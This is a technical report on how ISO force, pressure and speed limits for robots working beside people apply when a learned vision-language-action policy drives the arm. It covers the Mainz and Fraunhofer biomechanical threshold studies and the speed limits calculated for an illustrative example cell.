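# Contact forces and speeds of learned robot policies, and the limits for robots that work beside people

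## The robot cell, the learned policy and the safety limits in outline

An industrial robot arm is a chain of motor-driven joints with a tool, often a gripper, at its end. Factories have traditionally kept people away from moving arms, because an arm can strike a person or trap a hand against a table. Over the past two decades manufacturers have introduced lighter arms with rounded edges and more sensors, and many firms now run them in the open, next to workers. Limits on how fast the arm moves and how hard it presses then have to protect those workers.

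More recently, developers have begun to control robot arms with neural networks. A conventional program moves the arm along a path that a technician set in advance, whereas such a network, called a learned policy, computes a new path on each run from camera images. To judge whether the arm is safe for the person beside it, one needs to know how safety engineers define acceptable contact and exactly what the network sends to the arm.

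### What "collaborative" applies to

Sellers often call the lighter arms collaborative robots, or cobots, but the International Organization for Standardization has dropped the term. In the second part of ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots, ISO (2025) says that engineers can develop, verify and validate a collaborative application, but not a collaborative robot. The application includes the workpieces, the task program and the supporting machinery. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, defines an application similarly in its technical manual. An arm, its controller and a gripper or other tool make up a robot system, and that system together with worktables, conveyors and other machines makes up an application. The robot cell is that application on the shop floor, together with its guards and sensors.

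The reason for the change is that the arm alone determines little of the risk. ISO gives the example of two cells that do the same kind of handling, one moving a hot metal bolt, which is small but harmful, and the other a box of paper tissues, which is large but harmless. OSHA warns that even arms that can carry no more than 3 kg are used in very dangerous applications. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) warn in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of the contact limits, that people who believe a cobot's design makes it safe by itself take too few precautions.

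When a learned policy drives the arm, the trained network serves as the task program. On a plain reading of ISO's definition, loading a retrained network therefore changes the application, even if the arm, gripper and table stay the same, and the earlier assessment no longer covers the changed application.

ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025) treats a robot arm by itself as an incomplete machine. It limits the ISO 10218 series to workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults, so the series does not cover a robot in a private kitchen.

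### Two ways of protecting people

Power and force limiting allows contact between arm and person, but the cell must keep the force and pressure of that contact under a limit. Such cells usually have no fence, and a worker may, for example, accidentally reach into the arm's path, as the machine-safety consultancy IBF Solutions describes. The limit depends on the kind of contact. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 (ISO, 2016) defines quasi-static contact as contact in which the robot can clamp a body part between one of its moving parts and something else in the cell, as when a gripper pins a hand to the table. It defines transient contact as contact in which the body part can recoil, as when the arm knocks a forearm in free air. One collision can involve both, with a short impact followed by a sustained push. The limits also differ between body parts, so a push that is within the limit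 at the thigh may exceed it at the face. Because nobody knows when the worker will reach in, the arm must already be moving slowly enough, whenever contact is possible, for an impact to stay under the limit.

Speed and separation monitoring aims to prevent contact. A laser scanner or another sensor tracks where people are, and the robot slows or stops so that it never reaches a person while it is moving. ISO defined the protective separation distance in 2016 as the shortest permissible distance between any moving hazardous part of the robot and any person. This distance may be fixed, or it may vary with the robot's speed, because a fast arm travels further than a slow one before it stops. The arm may run fast while nobody is near, but in a cell where somebody is always near, an arm that stops each time a worker comes close gets little done.

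ISO's 2016 specification describes two other ways of working with a robot. In the first, the arm stays still under monitoring while a person is in the shared space, and in the second, the worker guides it by hand. Neither raises the problem discussed here, because a policy does not choose the motion in either case while a person is within reach.

### What a learned policy takes in and puts out

A learned policy is a neural network that turns camera images and the robot's own state into motion commands. Developers train it with demonstrations, trial and error, or both. People usually record the demonstrations by steering the robot through the task by remote control. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a learned policy that also takes an instruction in words. It is built from a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text from the web. The name dates from 2023 and the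 model RT-2, which outputs robot movements as if they were text.

Kadam and Parsa (2026) write the policy as π(A | o) in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works. The observation o consists of images from one or more cameras, the instruction, and the robot's readings of its own joints and gripper. The action chunk A is a short sequence [a₁, a₂, …, aₙ] of future motion commands that the network outputs in one pass. The observation usually covers only the present moment, which limits a robot working beside a person because a single image shows where a hand is but not which way it is moving.

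The content of each command varies. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models for Embodied Manipulation*, a 2025 survey, gives the common form as seven numbers, three to shift the gripper, three to rotate it, and one to open or close it. *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) presents a model whose chunks run to 30 steps, and each step holds, for each arm, target angles for seven joints, gripper movements and values for the fingers. The interface in *Rho* (2026) accepts targets for the joints or the gripper, either as absolute positions or as changes from the current one. In all of these, the arm commands are positions or movements, not forces. Policies for tasks such as polishing or inserting pegs sometimes also command force or stiffness. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that learned methods in that field mostly output reference values for position,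 force or stiffness, and leave the torque at each motor to a controller.

Policies output chunks partly to reduce the build-up of small errors and partly because large networks are slow. OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, runs about six times a second on a strong desktop graphics card, while robots take commands tens to hundreds of times a second. A chunk supplies the commands between runs. π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, needs 73 milliseconds to compute a chunk and can then feed the robot at up to 50 commands a second. Whoever deploys the model decides how much of a chunk the robot plays before it requests a new one. *Rho*, for instance, allows the controller to run the whole chunk or to replan after a shorter part of it. Within a chunk, the arm follows commands based on images taken before the chunk began, so playing more of the chunk means acting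 on older information.

The robot also pauses between chunks if it has to wait for the next one. If the network instead computes the next chunk while the current one is running, the two may not match, and the arm then jumps from one motion to the other. Kadam and Parsa describe a remedy, real-time chunking, which holds fixed the commands that will run before the new chunk is ready and makes the rest follow smoothly from them. However, the robot cannot change the fixed commands in response to anything its cameras pick up in that short interval.

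Many current VLAs also generate motion partly at random. Under flow matching, which Kadam and Parsa call the default in frontier systems, the network starts with random noise and reshapes it step by step into a chunk. *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026) states that once the network, its inputs and the numerical solver are fixed, the starting noise alone determines the chunk. Different starting noise can therefore produce a different motion in an identical scene. OSHA calls the movements of an ordinary robot application predictable as long as the workpiece and the surroundings stay the same. This does not hold for a flow-matching policy unless engineers also fix the noise, and even then the motion may still vary because no two camera images are quite alike.

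### From the plan to the motors

Four layers matter between a person's wish and the turning of a joint.

The top level is the subgoal plan, a list of steps in words or symbols that a person can read and, if the cell is set up for it, approve before the robot moves. In some systems, a planning model writes the steps and passes them to a separately trained policy. In others, such as π0.5, one network first writes the step as text and then computes the motion. Many VLAs go straight from instruction to movement without a plan, and *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025), a survey that separates planning from action in much the same way, treats the plan as an optional input.

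The policy comes next and produces the chunk of commands. Below it, the motion controller takes the commands one after another and works out what each motor must do. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) describes this as the normal division of labour between a VLA and a low-level controller. The controller often uses impedance control, which makes the arm behave like a spring and damper around its target position. If a table, a cup or a wrist blocks the way, the arm presses harder the further it is from its target. Most of the force that a person would feel therefore arises in the motion controller, two layers below the words that a person approved.

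The safety controller is separate from this chain. It reads sensors in the joints, and in some cells a scanner as well, and compares speed, force or distance with a limit set by an engineer. When a reading crosses the limit, it halts the arm, which is called a protective stop. ISO allows the functions that make an application collaborative to be built into the robot, a separate protective device, or a combination of the two. In every case they must be safety-rated, which means that somebody has assessed how likely each one is to fail dangerously and found the likelihood low enough for the job. A network with billions of parameters usually has no such assessment, but the safety controller does not depend on the network being safety-rated. It stops an arm that moves too fast whether the command came from a technician's program or a VLA. This protects people only if the controller measures the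 quantity that can hurt them.

### An example cell

A made-up cell will make the arithmetic concrete. It is an illustration; nobody has built it or measured it.

A seven-joint arm stands at a workbench without a fence. Its moving parts have a mass of 16 kg, and it carries another 1 kg of gripper and load. A VLA drives it with chunks of 50 position targets. The motion controller executes one target every 20 milliseconds, or 50 per second, so a full chunk lasts one second. These numbers are ordinary. π0 reaches the same rate, and the chunk is somewhat longer than the 30 steps in *From Pixels to Actions* or the 40 in a recent version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1, an open model for humanoid robots. If the controller executes a whole chunk, the final target is based on images about a second old, and a worker could easily have moved a hand into the arm's path since then.

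A worker stands beside the arm and fills trays, reaching in and out of the space that the gripper crosses. Both kinds of contact could happen here. The moving arm could hit a forearm as it passes, or the gripper could come down on fingers on the rim of a tray. Speed and separation monitoring would stop this arm for much of the shift, so power and force limiting is the obvious candidate, perhaps with a scanner that lets the arm speed up whenever the worker walks away.

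When a supervisor approves the subgoal "put the cup in the tray", the approval specifies which object goes where, but not the route, the speed, or how hard the gripper will press if something other than the tray is underneath. The VLA may produce a different route, speed and force for the next cup. This raises the question of whether anyone can keep the cell within limits set for each part of the human body.

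## Finding the force and pressure limit for each part of the body

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the second edition of ISO 10218-2, governs industrial cells. It replaces the 2011 edition and incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification that listed limits for individual parts of the body. Zanella and colleagues report that ISO moved those limits unchanged into Annex M of the new standard, so an older risk assessment that cites ISO/TS 15066 still has the current numbers. ISO (2025) still lists the 2016 document as a complement on the new standard's catalogue page.

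### Status and scope of the limits

ISO marks Annex M as informative, meaning that it gives guidance. Annex L, on the separation distance for speed and separation monitoring, is normative, meaning that it sets requirements. The requirements for contact are in the main text, which has a clause on power and force limiting among the safety requirements and another on biomechanical limits, the force and pressure that a body part may receive, in the chapter on verification and validation. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) describes the integration of ISO/TS 15066 as normative, which fits the clauses in the main text better than the table of numbers in Annex M. An engineer who used figures other than those in Annex M would be departing only from guidance, but would need good evidence for them, and most inspectors will probably expect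 the published values.

The ISO standard does not cover robots in homes or places open to the public, robots for medical use or personal care, or machines that lift people. It does cover automated laboratories. It therefore applies to an arm that fills trays in a factory, but not to the same arm clearing tables in a café. Engineers can still use the limits in the café, but the studies behind them tested only healthy adults, and café customers include children and frail people.

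ISO 10218-2 also does not cover the hazards of driving or walking when an arm rides on a mobile base, so it only partly covers a humanoid robot, even on a factory floor. ISO's separate standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, dates from 2014. In 2025, ISO was developing ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance, but had not published it. Balance is a separate problem because cutting the power in an emergency makes a fixed arm safe but makes a two-legged robot fall, possibly onto the person beside it.

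### The table and how to read a row

The limits are also in DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German statutory accident insurers, who commissioned much of the research. DGUV states that ISO/TS 15066 adopted its values. The original lists 29 points on the body, grouped into twelve regions. Each region has one force limit, but the pressure limit varies from point to point, so most pressures below are ranges. The last column is the clamping force multiplied by the factor.

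| Body region | Pressure when clamped (N/cm²) | Force when clamped (N) | Factor for a short impact | Force in a short impact (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 110–130 | 130 | none | none |
| Face | 110 | 65 | none | none |
| Neck | 140–210 | 150 | 2 | 300 |
| Back and shoulders | 160–210 | 210 | 2 | 420 |
| Chest | 120–170 | 140 | 2 | 280 |
| Abdomen | 140 | 110 | 2 | 220 |
| Pelvis | 210 | 180 | 2 | 360 |
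| Upper arms and elbows | 190–220 | 150 | 2 | 300 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 180–190 | 160 | 2 | 320 |
| Hands and fingers | 190–300 | 140 | 2 | 280 |
| Thighs and knees | 220–250 | 220 | 2 | 440 |
| Lower legs | 210–220 | 130 | 2 | 260 |

The row for hands and fingers matters most in the example cell, where the gripper may come down on a hand at the rim of a tray. The limit for clamping, or quasi-static contact, is 140 N, about the weight of a 14 kg object resting on the hand. For transient contact, which according to Zanella and colleagues lasts less than half a second, the limit doubles to 280 N. If the gripper strikes the hand against the tray and then keeps pressing, the first peak must stay under 280 N and the remaining force under 140 N.

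The factor applies to pressure as well, and the contact has to satisfy both limits. Suppose the gripper presses a hand with 130 N, which is under the force limit, but the tray's edge touches only 0.6 cm² of skin. The pressure is then about 217 N/cm², which is within the limit for a fingertip (270 to 300 N/cm²) but above the limit for the back of the hand (190 to 200 N/cm²). Nobody can say which part of the hand will be in the way, so it is sensible to use the lowest limit in the region.

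Contacts over a small area reach the pressure limit first, while large or padded ones reach the force limit first. For the hand, assuming evenly spread pressure, the two limits coincide at an area of about 0.7 cm², which is the 140 N force limit divided by the 190 N/cm² pressure limit. DGUV adds that a soft, broad contact still needs a force limit, because it can overload deeper tissue or knock the worker over without much pressure on the skin. It also reports that in most cells the clamping of hands and lower arms determines the design, and that pressure is the deciding limit because of the edges of tools and workpieces.

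The table gives clamping values for the head and face but no factor. DGUV still tells designers to lay out the cell so that the robot cannot touch the head, even under foreseeable misuse. If they cannot rule out contact, they must reduce such situations to a minimum and measure them. The robot must never touch the eyes or larynx. The neck has a factor, but DGUV also says it should be outside the robot's normal working area. In practice, this means keeping large movements low and setting safety-rated limits on the space the arm can enter.

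Those space limits matter more when a learned policy drives the arm. DGUV expects the integrator to look at the robot's paths and work out which body parts they could meet, for example when a worker leans over to watch or picks up a dropped part. This gives a definite answer for a fixed program, but a VLA's route can vary, so its recorded paths do not settle which rows of the table apply. A row applies if its body part could be somewhere the safety controller lets the arm go.

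### Where the numbers come from

The pressure limits come from the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed a small, slightly rounded metal block against 29 points on the bodies of 100 people, increasing the load until the pressure began to hurt. According to DGUV, the published limit is the third quartile of the results. Three quarters of the participants therefore began to feel pain at or below that pressure, so a contact exactly at the limit would be at least slightly painful for most people.

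DGUV's research institute, IFA, derived the force limits from 180 published sources. They refer to injuries below grade 1 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a trauma medicine scale whose first grade covers minor injuries. The table therefore uses two criteria, the onset of pain for pressure and the onset of slight injury for force. DGUV considered the force limits conservative enough but noted that further research was in preparation. The factor of two comes from a Japanese and a German paper, and DGUV reports that most factors in the literature are higher.

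Behrens and Elkmann (2019), in *From Head to Toe*, describe a search of more than 800 sources on mechanical loads and the body, covering work up to 2013. They kept only studies that had ethical approval, tested volunteers and caused nothing worse than a bruise. Few impact studies remained, and those rarely stated which level of harm they had measured. Behrens and Elkmann concluded that impact limits could not be derived from the literature.

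### The Fraunhofer measurements

The Fraunhofer IFF, an institute for factory automation in Magdeburg, ran three studies between 2015 and 2019 to replace the provisional values. Accident insurers provided most of the money. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, give the results for 112 volunteers of working age in five groups. They tested 28 of the 29 points. They left out the neck muscle because a load there might affect nerves that control vital functions, and they estimated its limits from the jaw muscle.

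For clamping, they used the same device that was used in Mainz. An operator turned a crank that slowly pushed a rod against the body, and the volunteer pressed a switch at the first slight pain to make the rod recoil. For impacts, they swung a pendulum of about 6.5 or 16.5 kg against the same points and raised its speed step by step, to at most 1.25 m/s, until the volunteer said stop. The threshold lay between the last painless blow and the first painful one, so they took the midpoint. Sleep masks and headphones kept the volunteers from tensing their muscles in advance.

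The studies tested each point with two surfaces. An aluminium block with rounded edges and a face 14 mm square, like the Mainz block, gave the pressure limits, and a piece of foam 30 mm wide gave the force limits. The studies produced about 29,000 individual results and caused no injuries.

The next table compares the resulting force limits with those currently in effect. Behrens and Pliske again took the third quartile and rounded it. A range means that the limits differed between points within a region.

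| Body region | Clamped, current (N) | Clamped, Behrens and Pliske (N) | Impact, current (N) | Impact, Behrens and Pliske (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 70–100 | none | 80–130 |
| Face | 65 | 50 | none | 70 |
| Neck | 150 | 50–60 | 300 | 80 |
| Back and shoulders | 210 | 70–100 | 420 | 110–200 |
| Chest | 140 | 60–90 | 280 | 110–120 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 60 | 220 | 80 |
| Pelvis | 180 | 100 | 360 | 150 |
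| Upper arms and elbows | 150 | 70–100 | 300 | 130–160 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 | 90–110 | 320 | 150–190 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 130–190 | 280 | 250–480 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 160–170 | 440 | 220–310 |
| Lower legs | 130 | 150 | 260 | 270–280 |

The new Fraunhofer values are lower than the current limits from the head down to the knees, often by half or more, except for the hands. They are slightly higher for the lower legs, and higher at seven of the nine points on the hands, in both clamping and impact. In the example cell, the limit for a blow to the forearm would drop from 320 N to between 150 and 190 N, so the arm would have to move more slowly. The gripper could come down on a hand with slightly more force at most points, but not at the ball of the thumb or on the back of the weaker hand.

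The current and new force limits probably differ partly because the current ones are based on slight injury and the new ones on the onset of pain, which occurs at a lower force. At the shoulder joint, the current clamping limit is three times the measured one.

In the force measurements, the impact threshold was less than twice the clamping threshold at 17 of the 28 tested points. It was 1.2 times the clamping threshold at the breastbone and 2.8 times at one finger joint. Doubling the clamping limit to set the impact limit is therefore cautious for the fingers but too high for much of the trunk.

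Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, analyse the same data and caution that the limits hold only for the tested points, since pain thresholds can vary considerably within a small area. They also strapped the body parts in place, whereas a free arm would move away, but they argue that the pendulum's recoil makes the test comparable to a free impact. Men and women had different thresholds in some body regions, so a limit depends on who works in the cell. Their proposed values assume a workforce that is 70% male.

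### The disagreement over pressure

The sharpest dispute is over the Mainz pressures. In their Fraunhofer study, Behrens and Pliske repeated the Mainz clamping test on a control group of eleven people, with the same device and block shape. Pain began at fairly similar forces in the two studies, but the Fraunhofer pressures were far lower at most points, especially where soft tissue covers the bone. They were 40 N/cm² for the abdomen, compared with 140 in the current table, and 70 for the palm, compared with 260. The values for the back of the hand were close, at 170 to 180 compared with 190 to 200, and the Fraunhofer value for the pelvic bone was higher.

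If the forces agree and the pressures do not, the most likely cause is how one of the teams calculated pressure. Behrens and colleagues point to the Mainz data for the abdomen, where the 90th percentile was 335 N/cm². It would take about 335 N to produce that pressure over even one square centimetre of soft abdomen, but the Mainz team reported a force of only 36 N. The Fraunhofer impact tests also cast doubt on the Mainz pressures. At 18 of the 28 points, the pressure that hurt in a brief impact was lower than the Mainz limit for lasting clamping. That would mean people tolerate a long squeeze better than a short blow, but the force tests showed the opposite.

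The Fraunhofer results also have weaknesses. The team tested only 11 people, compared with 100 in the Mainz study. Its pressure film did not cover the block's rounded edges, so the team had to estimate the missing values, and it lacked the budget to check those estimates with a computer model. Behrens and colleagues note that the Mainz team used a similar technique without reporting whether they had validated it. In South Korea, Park and colleagues independently tested 90 men at 15 points in 2019 and found pressures much closer to the Fraunhofer values.

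On balance, the Mainz pressures look too high for soft parts of the body. Behrens and Pliske strongly recommend their own values for future standards. *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a DGUV (accident insurers) web page, reports that the standards committees have the results and will take them into account in the next revision. Until then, the values in Annex M remain the published reference. The present standard allows a cell to stay below its limits, so a cautious integrator can use the lower of the two figures at each point. That is mostly the Fraunhofer figure for the trunk and arms, and the Annex M figure for force on the hand.

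### Whether the onset of pain is the right criterion

Behrens and colleagues, who helped measure these thresholds, doubt that pain should set the limit. They expect limits at the onset of pain to make robots slow, and they ask whether the lost productivity is justified. They also consider the pain threshold less objective than it seems, because emotions and nerve sensitivity affect it. They report from earlier studies that the first bruising or swelling from a blunt contact appears at roughly three times the load at which pain begins, and they want the field to discuss limits at the onset of injury as well.

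There is a good case for keeping pain as the basis for the limits. It is the earliest effect after discomfort that researchers can measure, so a limit at that point leaves a margin before any damage, and none of the 112 volunteers suffered even a slight injury. There is also much less evidence on injury. The pilot study that Behrens and Elkmann describe had groups of 14, 4 and 3 people and tested only points on the arm and hand. They found that magnetic resonance scans show injuries that are not visible on the skin, so a limit based on visible bruises could be too high. One line in their slides puts the pain thresholds above the injury thresholds, which contradicts the 2022 paper and may be a mistake.

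The choice may not have to be the same for every contact. DGUV reports that either criterion can apply, depending on the risk of collision that the assessment finds. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO/DTR 21260, 2025), a draft technical report that covers machines in general, is more explicit. It divides contacts by how often they can happen to the same person, allowing any number of contacts below the pain limit and harder contacts, with some risk of minor bruising, at most once a day.

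| Contact in the draft | How often | Force (N) | Pressure (N/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact, group 1 | any number of times | 44 | 56 |
| Impact, group 2 | at most once a day | 120 | 150 |
| Clamping, group 3 | any number of times | 22 | 28 |
| Clamping, group 4 | at most once a day | 43 | 54 |

The same limits apply to every body part up to the shoulders, and the draft rules out contact above the shoulders. They are far stricter than the robot limits, allowing 43 N on a clamped hand instead of 140 N. However, each force limit is almost exactly the pressure limit multiplied by 0.8 cm², the smallest contact area the draft allows in an evaluation. The force limits may therefore be meant mainly for small contacts, which would make the difference less striking. The draft also limits the energy of an impact to 0.18 joules per square centimetre for group 1 and 1.0 for group 2.

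ISO has not published the report. After a ballot that closed in September 2025, the draft went back to the committee. Even if ISO publishes it, it would be a technical report without requirements, and ISO 10218-2 would remain the specific standard for robot cells. The draft's division of contacts by frequency would also be hard to apply to a learned policy. To place a contact in the once-a-day group, an engineer has to know how often the arm will touch the same worker. If the policy chooses a new path on each run, somebody has to count the contacts over many runs to find out.

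## Turning a force limit into a speed limit

A robot arm exerts no contact force until it touches something, so an engineer has to convert the force limit for each body part into the highest speed at which the arm may touch that part. ISO/TS 15066 gives a formula for this, and Zanella and colleagues derive it in full.

### Two masses and a spring

The model treats the robot as a lump of mass m_R moving at speed v, and the body part as a lump of mass m_H at rest in its path. A spring of stiffness k between them represents skin and flesh. Both m_R and m_H are effective masses, meaning the inertia of each side at the point and in the direction of contact, which can differ a lot from its weighed mass.

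The spring pushes hardest when it is shortest. At that instant both lumps move at the same speed, because otherwise the spring would still be shortening or would already be lengthening. If no outside force acts, the two lumps together keep the momentum that the robot brought, so their common speed is m_R × v / (m_R + m_H). At that speed the pair has less kinetic energy than the robot had before the impact. The spring holds the difference:

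½ × m × v², where m = m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H)

Engineers call m the reduced mass. It is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. A spring that pushes with force F stores an energy of F² / (2k). If F is the limit for the body part, the highest permissible speed is therefore

v = F / √(k × m)

Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, call the result too cautious, partly because ISO assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the two bodies do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues reply that the formula does not need this assumption, because the force peaks at greatest compression, before any bounce. Their reply looks right, which leaves the masses and the spring as the possible sources of error in the model.

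### Speeds for the example cell

ISO's rule sets the robot's effective mass, m_R, at the load plus half the mass of the robot's moving parts. The arm in the example cell has 16 kg of moving parts and carries a 1 kg load, including the gripper, so m_R is 9 kg. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces ISO's masses and stiffnesses for the human body.

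Some of these masses differ from the weight of the body part itself. Zanella and colleagues explain that a forearm weighs about 1.4 kg but counts as 2 kg because part of the upper arm and shoulder recoils with it. A thigh counts as 75 kg, the weight of the whole person, because someone standing on a leg cannot pull it back.

If the body part cannot recoil, m_H is effectively infinite and the reduced mass equals m_R. The last column below uses this reduced mass and the lower force limit for clamping. Both speed columns are calculated for the example cell.

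| Body region | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Speed, free to recoil (m/s) | Speed, clamped (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 150 | 4.4 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Face | 75 | 4.4 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Neck | 50 | 1.2 | 1.30 | 0.22 |
| Back and shoulders | 35 | 40 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| Chest | 25 | 40 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Abdomen | 10 | 40 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Pelvis | 25 | 40 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
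| Upper arms and elbows | 30 | 3 | 1.15 | 0.29 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 40 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.27 |
| Hands and fingers | 75 | 0.6 | 1.36 | 0.17 |
| Thighs and knees | 50 | 75 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Lower legs | 60 | 75 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

For a free hand, the reduced mass is 9 × 0.6 / 9.6, or 0.56 kg. With a stiffness of 75,000 N/m and the 280 N limit for a short impact, the speed limit is 1.36 m/s. At that speed the arm has 8.4 joules of kinetic energy, but only about half a joule goes into the hand, because the hand is light and moves away ahead of the gripper. The flesh compresses by 3.7 mm, and the force peaks after about 4 milliseconds. The motion controller in this cell starts a new command only every 20 milliseconds, so the policy cannot reduce the peak force once contact has begun.

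If the same hand is pinned against the tray, the speed limit is 0.17 m/s, an eighth of the limit for a free hand. The lower force limit accounts for a factor of two, and the hand's inability to recoil accounts for a factor of four. Pinning lowers the speed limit for a forearm from 1.25 to 0.27 m/s, but for the chest only from 0.65 to 0.30 m/s, because even a free chest hardly recoils. Where a gripper descends on trays that a worker is filling, the limit for a pinned hand applies.

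The small body-side masses may also be too low. The 0.6 kg figure for a hand assumes that it swings freely at the wrist, but a worker who is gripping something or leaning on the hand presents more mass. In its free-impact tests, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) uses 5.3 kg for m_H, the mass of the measuring device that the robot strikes. That value would lower the example cell's limit for a free hand from 1.36 m/s to 0.56 m/s.

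### A heavier load or a stretched arm

The next table varies the robot's effective mass. The 12 kg row is for the example arm with 4 kg of gripper and load instead of 1 kg. The other two rows are for an arm whose posture halves or doubles its effective mass.

| Robot's effective mass (kg) | Free hand (m/s) | Free forearm (m/s) | Free chest (m/s) | Clamped hand (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.41 | 1.36 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
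| 9 | 1.36 | 1.25 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| 12 | 1.35 | 1.22 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 18 | 1.34 | 1.19 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

The robot's mass has little effect on the speed limit for a free hand, because the hand is so much lighter that it determines the reduced mass almost alone. For the chest and the clamped hand, the heavier load lowers the speed limit by 11 to 13%.

Posture does not appear in ISO's rule at all, although a real arm's effective mass changes with every movement. Pushing a door shows why: it feels heavy near the hinge and light at the handle. For an arm, the effective mass in the direction u is

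m_u = 1 / (uᵀ J D⁻¹ Jᵀ u)

where D describes how the arm's mass resists acceleration at each joint, and J, the Jacobian, converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. Read from right to left, the expression takes a push of one newton along u, turns it into torques at the joints, finds how fast the joints accelerate, and converts that back into acceleration along u. The less the point yields to the push, the larger its effective mass.

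An arm that reaches far out is therefore light when it moves up or down but heavy along its own length. When the arm is fully stretched, no joint can give way to a push from the tip towards the base, so the formula gives an infinite mass. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues, 2022) notes that ISO excludes this case by advising against contact near such postures.

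Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020), in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, measured how a robot arm's posture affects its contact force. They drove two collaborative arms, a UR10e and a KUKA LBR iiwa, down onto a force gauge that imitated a clamped hand, at 25 positions and at speeds from 0.20 to 0.40 m/s. For the UR10e, ISO's formula gives 280 N at 0.26 m/s wherever the impact happens. At that speed, the equation they fitted to their measurements gives about 480 N for a low impact 0.52 m from the base, about 240 N at the same height 0.89 m out, and about 180 N higher up at that distance. A speed that keeps the force well under the limit at full reach can therefore put it far over the limit near the base.

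Even the moving mass in ISO's rule is hard to obtain. Kirschner and colleagues tested four robots and found reliable joint masses from the manufacturer for only one, the UR10e. They calculate an effective mass of 10.9 kg for it. Svarny and colleagues get about 15 kg by the same rule, partly because their UR10e had a protective skin. For a clamped hand, the lower mass gives a speed limit about 17% higher.

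Effective mass also depends on the controller. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose an impedance controller that makes an arm react as if it were lighter. In a simulation of a simple three-joint arm, it cut the task time from 3.86 to 2.84 seconds. The controller needs accurate force readings and must act within the few milliseconds an impact lasts, and a simulation is weak evidence that real motors can respond that fast.

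For a fixed program, an engineer could calculate m_u along the path and set the speed accordingly. A VLA may take a different posture on each run, so the engineer has to use the largest m_u of any posture the safety controller permits, or have the controller recalculate the speed limit as the arm moves.

### When an edge touches instead of a surface

When the contact area is small, pressure is the deciding limit, and F in the same calculation becomes the pressure limit multiplied by the area. Suppose the gripper has an exposed edge 15 mm long and 2 mm wide, which is 0.3 cm². The strictest pressure limit on the hand is 190 N/cm² when clamped and twice that in a short impact, so the permissible forces are 57 N and 114 N. The speed limit falls from 1.36 to 0.56 m/s for a free hand, and from 0.17 to 0.07 m/s for a clamped hand. At 0.07 m/s, many tasks would take too long to be worth automating,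 so rounding or padding the edge is usually better.

As Zanella and colleagues point out, the permissible speed grows in proportion to the contact area, but on the back of the hand this holds only up to about 0.7 cm². Above that, the force limit sets the permissible speed and a larger area does not raise it, so their example of doubling the speed by doubling the area from 1 to 2 cm² does not hold there.

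The pressure calculation has two further errors, which have opposite effects. Force divided by area is an average, and the pressure under a hard edge peaks well above it, so the true safe speed may be lower. The calculation also keeps the stiffness fixed as the contact area shrinks. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021), in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, cite a 2019 Fraunhofer study that tested volunteers with blocks of different sizes. Pain began at a similar depth of deformation for every size, while the force differed. The body is therefore less stiff against a small block, and if depth determines when pain begins, halving the permissible force should cut the speed by about 30%, not by half. ISO's model covers only blunt contact, so none of this applies to blades, points or broken glass.

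### When the body part cannot move away

The formula matters most for clamping, but it also fails worst there, partly because of ISO's wording. Kirschner and colleagues show that ISO/TS 15066 defines quasi-static contact in two ways. One definition requires only that the body part cannot recoil, while the other also requires the contact to last for an extended time. Many robot arms spring back within a fraction of a second after hitting something. If such an arm strikes a hand on a table, the hand cannot recoil, but the contact is short. An engineer who classifies this contact as transient might then use the formula with 0.6 kg, the mass of a free hand.

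In the example cell, an arm that hits a pinned hand at the free-hand speed of 1.36 m/s would, by the same model, press with about 1,100 N, four times the limit for a short impact. Halving the force limit but keeping the hand's mass at 0.6 kg still gives 0.68 m/s, while the clamped calculation gives 0.17 m/s. Zanella and colleagues find that ISO's approach has this problem across the body. It lowers the force limit for clamping without changing the mass, so it may understate the risk, most of all for the neck, arms and hands.

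Kirschner and colleagues tested the more careful version of the formula, with an immovable hand and a limit of 280 N, on four robots. They rounded the speeds down, most to about a tenth below the formula's values, and then drove each robot into a measuring device at one point near its base and another further out.

| Robot | Effective mass used (kg) | Speed (m/s) | Force near the base (N) | Force further out (N) |
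|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR10e | 10.87 | 0.28 | 316 | 230 |
| KUKA LWR iiwa 14 | 6.75 | 0.36 | 368 | 279 |
| Techman TM5-700 | 11.35 | 0.28 | 427 | 292 |
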